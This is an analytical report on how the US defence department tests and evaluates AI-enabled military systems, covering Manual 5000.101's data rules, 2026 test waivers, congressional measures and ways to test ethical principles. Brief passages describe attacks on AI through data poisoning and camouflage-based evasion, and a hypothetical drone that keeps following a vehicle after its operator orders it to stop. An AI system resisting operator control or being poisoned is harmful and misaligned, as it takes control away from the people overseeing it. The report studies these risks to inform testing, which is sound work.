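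This distinction has a good technical basis. Every labelled example has a known right answer, so a tester can count the errors. A reinforcement learner may make a move that looks wrong by itself but turns out well ten moves later, and a language model can answer the same question well in many ways.

The manual excludes generative models, but it says test plans must account for anything that could push a system outside its expected limits, and its examples include hallucinations, a fault of generative models.

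Exclusion from the manual does not exempt a system from testing. According to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, the manual's parent policy, Instruction 5000.98, covers all systems the department buys through its acquisition system. Testers of a generative system would therefore still have to plan an operational test, but without procedures written for AI.

### The four data sets

The most specific rules in the manual concern data. Each programme must have a plan that identifies four sets.

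| Data set | Purpose | Who may see it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Developers and testers | Testers may not use it to judge operational performance |
| Validation | Check the learning and adjust the model's settings | Developers and testers | It comes from the same population as the training data |
| Test | Measure the model once learning is complete | Developers and testers | It may come from that same population |
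| Independent test | Judge performance in operational conditions | Testers only | It shares no example with the other sets and includes unfamiliar ones |

"Population" here means the source of the examples. If every training image comes from one desert range, so do the validation images, and the test images might too. A high score on any of these sets would be little evidence that the model works in a forest.

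Developers and testers share the third set so that both evaluate the model consistently, but sharing makes it a poor final test. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a detector, each of which would find 90% of vehicles in the long run, and measures them all on the same 1,000 vehicles. The standard error of each score is about 0.95 percentage points. If the versions made unrelated errors, the best of them would score about 92% by luck, and the developer would choose it. Real versions share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still disappear on images not used to make the choice.

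That is why test agencies must keep the independent set from developers, with help from a "trusted agent" appointed by the programme manager. The manual does not define "trusted agent". The programme manager must also give the test team access to the developer's data and trained models. Testers need the training data to check that it has no images in common with the independent set.

The no-overlap rule does not exclude near-duplicates. Two video frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different examples but nearly the same picture, so a programme could follow the rule and still use a test set that mostly measures memorisation. Test plans must also describe how the sets differ in origin and in the conditions they cover, which could help an attentive reviewer notice the problem.

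The independent set must contain unfamiliar examples because the enemy will present the system with such examples. It must also represent real operations, draw on existing planning scenarios and allow for faulty inputs. The manual does not specify what share of the examples should be unfamiliar or require a separate score for the unfamiliar ones. That share can determine whether a detector passes, as the share of fog did in the earlier example.

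Test agencies must define criteria for judging whether a test was adequate. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment. A programme needs both measures because photographs of bright pink tanks, for example, would differ greatly from the training data but be useless for predicting the model's performance in war.

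The independent set should also grow, because an army meets new vehicles and new forms of camouflage, and early sets rarely hold enough examples of each condition to support a conclusion. If a detector finds all of 29 vehicles in some condition, testers can be about 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of vehicles in that condition, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05. Six types of vehicle in four kinds of weather, by day and by night, make 48 combinations, so meeting this standard in each one requires at least 1,392 examples, and more if the detector misses any.

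Expanding the secret test set makes new scores not directly comparable with earlier ones. Testers could keep a fixed core of secret examples and report scores on it separately. They could also choose not to expand the set, since the manual lists expansion among the things that model testing "may include", although it does require withholding the set from developers.

### A target-recognition system in three stages of testing

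In a hypothetical example, a drone's camera feeds a detector that draws boxes around armoured vehicles for a human operator. The manual's procedures would take this system through three stages.

In the model test, testers run the detector by itself on stored video. They have to consider that two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because training involves chance. They may track bias, instability and resistance to attack as well as the number of vehicles found. If the detector falls short, its developers retrain it until it reaches the required performance. The manual words most of this stage as optional.

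The integration test is mandatory. Engineers load the detector onto the drone's computer, which may be too small for the original model. They might compress the model by storing its numbers less precisely, and testers then have to consider whether it still finds the same vehicles. Testers examine the model together with the other components and the operator, and work out the consequences of errors, since wrongly flagging a bus may matter far more than missing a truck. For rare or dangerous conditions, they can combine live equipment with simulation.

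In the operational test, crews fly realistic missions. The test agency has to judge whether the whole system helps them do the job, so it looks at response times, the usability of the screen and the quality of the instructions. It also examines whether operators can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice odd behaviour in time to react. The evaluation must also cover the department's five ethical principles for AI. A detector with an excellent score on stored video could fail this test if the crew has learned to ignore the boxes it draws because of false alarms.

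Live-fire tests must also include attacks on the AI itself. These include data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the data a model learns from, and evasion, such as painting a tank with a pattern that makes the drone classify it as a lorry.

Testing continues after delivery. The programme manager must set out in advance what will trigger a new test, such as a different camera or a model update. Test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift, a gradual change in what the system encounters, and must support returning to an earlier version if performance drops.

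### What the manual fixes and what it leaves to each programme

The manual fixes the property to be tested, one of the four elements of a test, in broad terms. Testers must judge the system's effectiveness and suitability and, where relevant, its survivability and lethality. They must also examine matters such as safety, security and how well people can interpret the system's decisions. Each programme must turn these into something measurable, such as how well the system finds armoured vehicles at dusk.

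The manual requires a test strategy to include model metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall", which makes these three examples rather than a fixed list. The glossary defines all three. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real targets that it finds.

The choice of metric matters a great deal when targets are rare. If 100 of 10,000 image tiles contain an armoured vehicle, a detector that finds 90 of those tiles and raises 60 false alarms has a recall of 90%, a precision of 60% and an accuracy of 99.3%. A broken detector that never raises an alarm has a recall of zero but an accuracy of 99%. A programme that chose accuracy as its main metric, with a pass mark of 98%, would accept the broken detector. The manual does not forbid that choice, although a competent test team would notice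 the problem.

The manual fixes the outline of the procedure: separate data sets, an integrated system, realistic users and attacks by an adversary. The programme chooses the scenarios, the number of examples and the mix of conditions.

Under the manual, a model must reach "the required performance metrics as defined during the requirements management process", so the people who specify what the military needs also decide how well the model must perform. The manual itself sets no minimum score for any metric or type of system.

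The manual's approach is mostly what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based, with a few prescriptive rules about data. Leaving the pass mark open is defensible because the right mark depends on the use. But a programme under pressure to deliver may ask for less than the mission needs, and the manual sets no minimum for testers to cite. Testers must gather evidence "across the full space" of operating conditions, so they can at least show where a system that passed is weak.

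In January 2026 the department replaced the joint requirements system that set these requirements, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Outsiders now have fewer ways to learn how systems perform in testing, because DOT&E had removed its public reports from its website by August 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

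### The guidebooks of 2025

A different Pentagon office, responsible for developmental testing, published two nonbinding guidebooks the following year. They cover earlier testing, which is meant to find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) explains why testers can no longer test many AI components comprehensively. Small changes in input can alter the output, the models have huge numbers of parameters that are hard to interpret, and their behaviour depends in complex ways on the training data. Developers also change the systems quickly. All of this makes it hard to generalize from particular tests to a buyer's decision.

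The manual's main remedy is to involve testers from the start, so that they can object to requirements that no feasible test could check and influence the plan for how troops will use the system. It also recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software has a given property.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September and covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It recommends repeated testing as a system's abilities grow, extensive simulation, adversarial tests and further tests after the military accepts the system. It also describes assurance cases, which are structured arguments from evidence, and certification for one task at a time. Certifying tasks separately suits a system whose future uses are uncertain,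 because a programme can approve the uses it has tested and add others later.

One weakness of the manual's approach to pass marks is that it relies on the requirements process to define adequate performance. The September guidebook's list of the main difficulties in testing autonomous systems includes requirements that are "too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". If a programme requires only "reliable detection in relevant environments", its testers could follow every procedure in the manual and still have no agreed basis for failing the system.

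The guidebooks sensibly recommend early involvement to address this, but a programme manager can ignore that advice. The autonomy guidebook says it "is not a directive".

### What Congress's auditors found

In *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared Pentagon testing policy with the methods of leading companies. GAO focused on binding policies because programmes generally do not have to follow guidance. It assessed the parent Instruction 5000.98 rather than the AI manual, so its findings apply to the manual indirectly.

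GAO looked for four practices: involving testers in early decisions, testing in repeated cycles, using digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a system), and collecting users' views throughout. It found parts of these in the policies for software and for urgent purchases, but they were largely missing from the policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending.

GAO examined eight programmes, and officials in nearly half of them said they had not consulted testers when they wrote the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers described cases in which getting data and models from a contractor took an extra year of negotiation. The AI manual gives testers a right to the training data, but that right is hard to use if the department signed a contract without it. The manual tells test organisations to help programme managers with contract terms on access, but they can only do so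 if someone asks them in time.

The manual has stricter requirements for repeated testing than Instruction 5000.98, the instruction it supports. GAO found that the instruction requires test plans with repeated cycles only for programmes on the software route. The manual requires testing on every route to keep pace with the AI model's development.

GAO made 13 recommendations. In responses printed in the report, the department and the services agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The dates below come from GAO's later progress record, which listed all 13 as still open.

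| Addressee | Recommendations | Response | Planned completion, as of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense, on test and engineering policy | 3 | Partly agreed with all | End of 2026 |
| Air Force | 3 | Agreed with all | End of 2026 |
| Army | 3 | Agreed with all | End of 2027 |
| Navy | 3 | Partly agreed with two, rejected one | End of 2027 for two, no date for the third |
| Secretary of Defense, on acquisition policy | 1 | Agreed | January 2028 |

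The Navy rejected a proposal for formal agreements on how users would give feedback during testing. It replied that it already instructed programmes, through its policy, to work with fleet operators. GAO did not accept this as equivalent to formal agreements.

The department considered it sound to involve testers in acquisition strategies, but objected that a test policy could not require this until the acquisition policy changed. That change, the last in the table, is due in January 2028. Until then, the early involvement that the guidebooks recommend depends largely on programme managers, who, according to Navy testers, have little incentive to seek it.

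### Restraint or a gap

Excluding newer techniques from the manual was arguably honest, because in 2024 nobody had a settled way to measure a generative model's reliability across open-ended military tasks. A detailed procedure that did not work would have given false assurance. Schuett and colleagues gave similar reasons that year for keeping evaluation requirements for frontier AI abstract. The developmental testing office separately reached much the same conclusion, and its February guidebook leaves emerging problems in testing generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to future releases.

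Meanwhile the military has used generative AI in war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude during Operation Epic Fury, through a platform called Maven Smart System. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2026, reports 378 military uses of AI as of February. Those GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The total does not show how many uses fall outside the manual.

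None of the three documents fully covers a language model that advises a commander. The manual excludes generative AI, the first guidebook leaves much of that subject for later, and the second omits decision aids that do not act physically.

The manual is even harder to apply to systems that combine different types of model. GAO describes Maven as detecting and identifying objects in imagery and video, the kind of task for which the manual's data rules were designed. If a language model then summarises those detections, the manual's AI-specific procedures cover only part of the system. The manual tells testers to consider each model in a system and their combined results, but it does not explain what to do when one model is of an excluded type.

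The exclusion also creates a poor incentive. Two firms could offer the army the same target-recognition service, one using a conventional detector and the other a generative model that answers questions about images. The manual would clearly require testing on a secret set with unfamiliar examples only for the first, although the second is probably harder to predict.

The department could have made the exclusion narrower, because much of the manual does not depend on supervised learning. Testers of a language model can withhold test questions from its developer, run the model on the hardware that troops will use, check whether officers trust it too much, and decide in advance which updates require a new test. The metrics and some of the data rules need rethinking for generative AI, so it would have been reasonable to suspend only those and apply the rest.

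The exclusion also has no end date. The manual is due to be updated when procedures mature, but it doesn't specify who will decide that they have. The office that would have to write the update has since lost its directorate for policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

In mid-July 2026 the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) still listed 5000.101 in its *DoW Manuals & Publications*, with the original date and no amendments. DOT&E also listed it that month as one of five manuals under Instruction 5000.98. The manual is therefore probably still in force in December 2026, with the exclusion unchanged. The department planned to revise its wider testing policies by the end of the year, and could replace the manual or extend it to generative AI at the same time.

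## Waiving test requirements for speed: the Pentagon in 2026

Military programmes must follow Manual 5000.101 only because the department that issued it requires them to, and the department can also excuse them. In a memorandum dated 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Secretary Pete Hegseth created a board with the power to do so (Department of War, 2026).

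### What the memorandum orders

Hegseth wants the armed forces to adopt AI much faster, and he lists test and evaluation as one of the "blockers", alongside data sharing, contracting, hiring and the approvals that software needs to run on military networks. The under secretary for research and engineering sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement not set by statute and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution.

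The memorandum also requires the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI work, to arrange deliveries so that troops can have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this speed of delivery as a primary criterion when they choose future models. The CDAO must also report every month on how quickly seven lead projects deploy their systems.

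These measures do not abolish testing. Testers who have already prepared a secret set of questions or images can run it on a new model within days, but thirty days is very short for operational testing with real crews. Hegseth orders the CDAO to set criteria for robust experimentation, but the memorandum requires no minimum amount of testing within the 30 days.

### Why delay is also a risk

Hegseth argues that if an enemy improves its systems every month, a force that spends a year testing will fight with an old model, and soldiers may die because of it. He concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also expects to learn from use, with troops trying a system, reporting problems "within days not years" and receiving an update.

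A hypothetical example shows when this reasoning holds. Suppose a unit's detector misses 20 enemy vehicles a month. A new model would miss only 10 a month, but it has a one-in-four chance of a hidden fault that would make it miss 60. A full test would find the fault but takes three months. If the unit tests first, it keeps using the old detector for those three months and misses 60 vehicles in total.

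If the unit deploys the new model at once, and crews notice any fault after a month and switch back, the expected number of misses over the three months is

0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × (60 + 20 + 20) = 47.5

and deploying at once is better. If nobody notices the fault, the expected number is

0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 180 = 67.5

and the unit should have tested first.

Feedback from users can probably replace much of the testing for clumsy screens and false alarms, but it is a poor substitute for measuring misses. An operator who looks at a marked box and sees a bus inside knows it is a false alarm. A missed tank has no box around it, so the crew may learn of it only when the tank fires or when an analyst reviews the footage later.

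The memorandum's measures of success do not solve this problem. Hegseth wants to base future funding decisions mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. But people may often use a tool that is fluent but unreliable, and its effect on a mission can be hard to separate from the effects of other events that day.

### What the board cannot waive

Before January, a programme manager had to follow a test requirement whether it came from Congress or from a department manual. Now the board can lift a manual's requirements in a monthly meeting, but only Congress can lift those it set itself.

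Congress requires operational and live-fire testing by law, but the law applies mainly to major weapons programmes. According to Military Times, the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route for fielding new equipment, falls outside the formal mandate of DOT&E, the operational test office. The data rules in Manual 5000.101, including the secret test set, are department policy rather than law. On a plain reading of the memorandum, the board could excuse a programme from them, even where the law still requires some operational test. The memorandum does not show which test requirements, if any, the board has since waived.

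This complicates the usual advice to put the stable parts of a standard in law and the changeable parts in an annex or manual. Officials who can easily update the details can also remove them, and for machine learning those details include most of what makes a test informative.

### A smaller test office

The department had already reduced its capacity to test. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to keep only 30 civilian posts and ended the office's contractor support (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025).

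GAO reviewed the results in June 2026. Military Times reports from GAO's figures that the testing office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order and 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Excluding military staff, that is roughly two programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four afterwards.

The workload per person therefore grew even though the list became shorter. Officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes or unfamiliar types of weapon. They said this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Stopping a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

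DOT&E oversees an especially small share of fast-track programmes. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of that route. Some officers feared that the armed services could use the route to avoid testing that the law would otherwise require. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

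Hegseth defended the May order as a way to save $300 million a year and improve readiness. When he announced wider purchasing reforms that November, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and the office added units for cyber and space.

These findings cover all kinds of weapons, and GAO did not report a case in which an AI system failed because it hadn't been tested properly. Much of the evidence about risk comes from officers whose office lost staff, and they may judge the cuts more harshly than others would. The list is also shorter for several reasons, including finished tests and cancelled programmes. Even so, an office with less time for each programme would struggle to examine a new model every month.

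### The argument over the 30-day target

Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that many of the barriers to adopting AI should have been removed long ago. But in August 2026 they criticized the department for removing them without building up the staff, policies and facilities needed to evaluate the AI it was adopting. In May the department had raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in its capacity to evaluate models.

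They see two dangers in short evaluations. Generative models write confident recommendations with precise coordinates, which can lead operators to accept them too readily. And if nobody has identified how a model fails, operators may stop trusting it and work around it. Both excessive trust and lack of trust come from users not knowing when the model is likely to be wrong. A test that reports errors separately for each task would help with both.

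Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark to show how unreliable the models can be. Frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of its short factual questions. The benchmark dates from spring 2025, so it did not test the models the department was deploying in 2026. The wide range supports their point better than the high rates do, because a buyer can't infer how a model will do on one task from how it did on another.

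The Pentagon also reportedly missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the seven lead projects. Those demonstrations could have provided early evidence that trials with users find faults quickly.

The department had presented its case to Congress in May, before this criticism appeared. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) gave the view of the CDAO, which he heads. His main example is Maven, the targeting platform that US forces used in Operation Epic Fury. He argues that earlier military software kept troops at a distance from the engineers and often arrived obsolete or solved the wrong problem. Maven's engineers worked beside the analysts and built the software around how the analysts made decisions. He says combat has validated this approach and the remaining question is how to extend it to more than three million users.

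He reports that Maven and a related data platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets, and that the time to coordinate targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. These are large gains if the targets were correct. But he gives no rate of wrong identifications and no comparison with analysts working without the software, so his statement is evidence of speed and scale but provides little evidence of accuracy.

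Maven is also a poor example to cite in support of a 30-day target. Stanley calls it the result of a seven-year journey that began with one narrow task, finding objects in drone video. The engineers had years to learn how the analysts worked and where the software failed. They have not had that time with a general-purpose model released last month, even if it runs on the same platform.

Training is another weak point, because an approach that relies on users to find faults needs users who can recognize them. Stanley writes that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models, has more than 1.2 million users and has delivered training to more than 30,000 people. If those figures are comparable, about one user in forty has had the training.

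### What the existing guidance told programmes to test

Waiving requirements matters more if they are useful. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the guidance for programmes on the software acquisition pathway, the department's main route for buying software. They used documents in place in November 2025, two months before Hegseth's memorandum.

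They invented two programmes. One would combine images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other was conventional software for planning fuel-efficient flights, included to separate problems specific to AI from general weaknesses in the guidance. They took both through the planning that the pathway requires and rated the documents' support on five concerns. They called support "explicit" if the documents gave a direct instruction, role or trigger, "partial" if they were relevant but too vague to follow consistently, and "absent" if they gave no meaningful guidance.

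For the targeting system, the guidance explicitly supported only one concern, testing. It gave partial support to the other four (data, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep over the system's life, and human oversight). For example, it did not clearly require a programme to link each release to the data and model behind it. After a targeting failure, the team might be unable to tell whether a software attack, poisoned data or a fault in the model had caused it.

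The good result for testing depends on guidance that is easy to overlook or set aside. The pathway's core instructions require a test strategy, but the AI-specific content, such as how to judge a system whose answers vary, came from supplementary CDAO guidance. Lugo and Davis warn that an office unaware of that guidance might fall back on tests designed for conventional software.

Frequent updates would put the most strain on upkeep, and the guidance only partly specified when to retrain a model or how to detect falling performance. This gap may be somewhat smaller than Lugo and Davis found, because Manual 5000.101, which is not in their list of principal documents, requires programmes to define triggers for new tests. One analyst made all the ratings, and the programmes were hypothetical. The study can show where written instructions are vague, but a capable team may still do good work with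 them.

### What the president and Congress require

President Trump issued a directive on national security AI in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) names "assurance" as one of its four pillars, along with adoption, adaptation and accountability. It calls for rigorous testing and evaluation, and also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI.

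The public text of NSPM-11 calls for the most advanced models "without delay" but sets no 30-day limit. Kane and Chaudhry write that it requires agencies to deploy new models within a month, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's memorandum. They also write that it does not say which office is responsible for assurance, though it names the officials who must produce the test methods. Their complaint about funding is fairer, since the text provides no money and makes a planned AI test range depend on future appropriations. Standard test methods would settle much of the testing procedure, but the text sets no pass marks.

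Congress had already required some assessment. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires a team under the head of the CDAO to write a common framework for assessing the department's AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures and compliance with ethical principles.

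| Deadline | What the department must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name lead organisations for different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess every major AI system with it |

The team must match its assessment to the risk of the final use, which is sensible because the same model may summarise invoices or suggest targets. But the act makes assessment compulsory only for "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users in the department each year, among other conditions. A targeting tool with 300 expert users would not need the assessment, however much harm its errors could do.

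Because section 1533 is a statute, the Barrier Removal Board can't cancel the assessments due by 2028. It might still be able to waive details of the framework, which the department will write itself. The team's leader also heads the office responsible for meeting the 30-day target, so there is some risk that the framework will require only what can be done in 30 days.

Other parts of the act deal with particular uses. According to Lawfare, section 1061 strengthens congressional oversight of autonomous weapons, and section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI.

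*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a different approach, a Senate bill from October 2026 by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would have to report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding that the problem is material. These duties do not require a test before deployment, so the department would learn about faults that a company already knows of.

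Congress has also considered putting the 30-day target into law. In May 2026 a House subcommittee published its part of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Section 1512 would make deployment within 30 days an objective for the department's shared AI platforms and would order the CDAO to measure how long evaluation takes. The process would still have to comply with all applicable test requirements in law, policy and guidance, but a policy that the board has waived arguably no longer applies, which weakens this safeguard.

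Section 1513 of the same draft would require new policies for autonomous weapons and for AI that influences decisions about using force, such as tools that recommend targets. The amount of operational testing would depend on the risk of the mission and the consequences of error.

The House passed its version of the whole act in July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. That text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026), has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. GAO had asked whether DOT&E had enough power over its leadership posts, and DOT&E had taken its public reports offline.

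### Whether a waiver is a flexible standard

Both a waiver and a flexible standard let a programme avoid a test that does not suit it, but under a flexible standard somebody still has to decide what the standard leaves open. Manual 5000.101 lets each programme choose its metrics and pass mark, but it requires a result on data that the developer has not seen. If the board waives that requirement without replacing it, the programme no longer has to produce such a result.

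A well-designed waiver can come close to a flexible standard. For example, the board could let a unit use a new vehicle detector for drone video for 90 days before the usual tests, for reconnaissance only. Crews would record false alarms, and analysts would search a random sample of the unmarked video for missed vehicles, which crews can't see. These checks would replace the usual tests during that period.

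The government already attaches such conditions elsewhere. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year. The head of the agency must report each exception in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Hegseth's memorandum requires no time limit, substitute test or written record for the board's waivers. Section 1513 of the House draft would add some protection by calling for safeguards and notifications when a system receives conditional or temporary approval.

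It also matters who grants the waiver. Under Manual 5000.101, DOT&E, whose job is to find out whether weapons work, approves exceptions for the systems it oversees. The under secretary who sets up the Barrier Removal Board also receives the monthly progress reports on the lead projects, which focus on speed. That official may make careful decisions, but will hear about every delay immediately and about an undetected fault much later, if at all.

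The best argument for waivers is that some requirements don't suit some systems. For example, a rule requiring a full operational test after every update would be unworkable for a model that its supplier changes each month. But if the board keeps waiving the same rule for the same reason, the department would do better to amend it, for instance by specifying which changes need a full test and which need only a short one. Every programme could then plan for the new rule, and testers would still have a requirement to enforce.

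## Turning ethical principles into design steps and test criteria

Missed vehicles and false alarms are fairly easy to count, but Manual 5000.101 also requires testers to evaluate whether an AI system is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Pentagon adopted these five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and someone has to interpret each one before a system can be tested against it.

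### From five words to a test plan

The table shortens the wording in CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, an online guide for project teams.

| Principle | What the department undertakes |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they build and use |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation |
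| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within them |
| Governable | Systems do their intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and have a way for people to disengage them |

Some of these principles are much easier to turn into tests than others. "Governable" implies a control that somebody can try to use. "Equitable" requires only deliberate steps to reduce bias, so a project that took those steps and still had a badly biased detector would satisfy the literal wording.

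Under Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense considers the five principles, among other factors, when judging whether a system is operationally effective and suitable. The manual assigns them no weights or minimum scores, so a poor result on one principle does not automatically fail a system. It refers testers to the toolkit for specifics.

The toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. It marks some questions as gates, which a project should settle before moving to the next stage. CDAO expects projects to define many of the metrics and thresholds for these gates themselves. A tester who follows the binding manual's references is therefore led to a voluntary guide, and then to criteria that the project wrote for its own system.

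The rule for autonomous weapons is somewhat firmer. Directive 3000.09 requires their developers to show that they have plans for staying consistent with the principles, but it does not set a result that those plans must achieve.

### What eleven companies did with the worksheets

The toolkit grew partly out of earlier work by the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys prototypes from commercial technology companies. DIU published its guidelines in November 2021 after about 18 months of work, according to Vergun's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*. The guidelines consist of worksheet questions for the planning, development and deployment stages.

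A DIU spokesperson called the guidelines "highly prescriptive and rooted in action" in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021). But they are management-based in Coglianese and Lazer's terms, because they require a company to say which metrics it will use and how it will handle errors, but let it choose the metrics.

Eleven companies tried the worksheets on real prototypes in 2022. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*, from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), reports that some companies first sent answers so short that reviewers couldn't tell whether the project complied. One did not want to explain how it checked for bias because it feared giving away commercial secrets. DIU resolved this by promising confidentiality and explaining that it needed a description of the metrics, not the source code.

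A worksheet takes roughly two to six hours, so the three stages take about 6 to 18 hours per project, plus the reviewers' time. Each project had a programme manager, a technical expert and help from a team of technical and ethical specialists. DIU considered this a heavy demand on staff, even though it had tried to keep the process light.

Companies that understood the guidelines well also tended to perform better overall, and DIU suggested that buyers treat this understanding as a sign of competence when comparing bids. The evidence is weak because it comes from only eleven companies, and a well-staffed firm would probably do better at both anyway.

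Monitoring after delivery was the weakest part. Military customers rarely set aside money for it, and many relied on the supplier to monitor its own system. DIU knew of no audit of a deployed AI system anywhere in the department.

DIU also told companies that completing the process means only that they have raised and documented the issues, not that they have resolved them. This probably makes companies more candid, but a completed worksheet is therefore a poor substitute for a test result.

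### One drone and two principles

This example applies two of the principles to a single system to show what a test result would involve. Suppose the drone from the earlier example can also steer itself to follow a vehicle that its detector has marked as military. A human operator still decides whether anyone attacks. The limits in the table are invented.

| Step | Governable | Equitable |
|---|---|---|
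| Harm feared | The drone keeps following a vehicle after the operator tells it to stop | The detector marks civilian minibuses as military far more often in one district than in others |
| Design requirement | The operator regains control within two seconds, and the drone flies home if the radio link fails | The detector wrongly marks no more than 2% of civilian vehicles in any district |
| Test | Crews try to take control during jamming, false sensor readings and radio failure | Testers count false alarms by district and vehicle type, on images the developer has not seen |
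| Evidence | Response times and failures for each type of fault, and cases where the crew should have stepped in but did not | A separate false-alarm rate for each district, with its margin of error |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | The official who approves the drone for use | The same official, for named districts |

The difficult part of applying the "governable" principle is finding the situations in which control might fail. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) tries systems-theoretic process analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts start from a loss, such as a drone that nobody can call back, and work out the chains of events that could lead to it.

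The researchers applied the method to disengaging a drone's AI control during electronic attack, sensor deception and communication failure. They proposed backup systems, better operator displays and tests against a simulated enemy. Testers can also use each chain to set the starting conditions for a test and decide where to put recording instruments. The researchers call the exercise a rough sketch, and it involved no real aircraft. It shows how to find requirements that testers can check, but gives no evidence that a drone built to them would be safer.

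If such a requirement allows control to fail to return in at most 1% of attempts, showing with about 95% confidence that it is met takes 299 attempts without a failure, by the earlier calculation for detectors. Repeating this for all three types of fault takes 897 attempts, so most of them would have to be simulated.

A working control also does little good if nobody uses it. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, describe how the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C in 2003, killing three people. The operators had the time and the means to stop the engagements but did not, because they had been trained to trust the system even when it reported something odd. Testing the stop control alone would not have revealed this problem.

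Patriot's tests before the war included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of missions, many with features that had not appeared in testing. Razin and Alexander stress that the accidents had many causes, but suggest that studying how far crews trusted the system might have helped prevent them. For the drone, testers could occasionally show crews a wrong marking without warning and record how often the crews overrule it.

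The toolkit also recommends software that estimates how competent a model is to judge a particular image, for instance by detecting that the image is unlike the training data. CDAO presents this as covering the part of "governable" that concerns detecting unintended consequences. The software needs its own pass mark, because crews will soon ignore a warning that appears on every tenth vehicle.

"Equitable" depends more on how testers divide the results. Suppose the test set has 9,000 civilian vehicles from a northern district and 1,000 from a southern one, and the detector wrongly marks 1% of the northern vehicles and 8% of the southern ones as military targets. That makes 170 false alarms in 10,000 vehicles, or 1.7%, so the detector would meet an overall limit of 2%. It fails the limit in the table because of its error rate in the south, where a civilian driver is eight times as likely to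 be marked as in the north.

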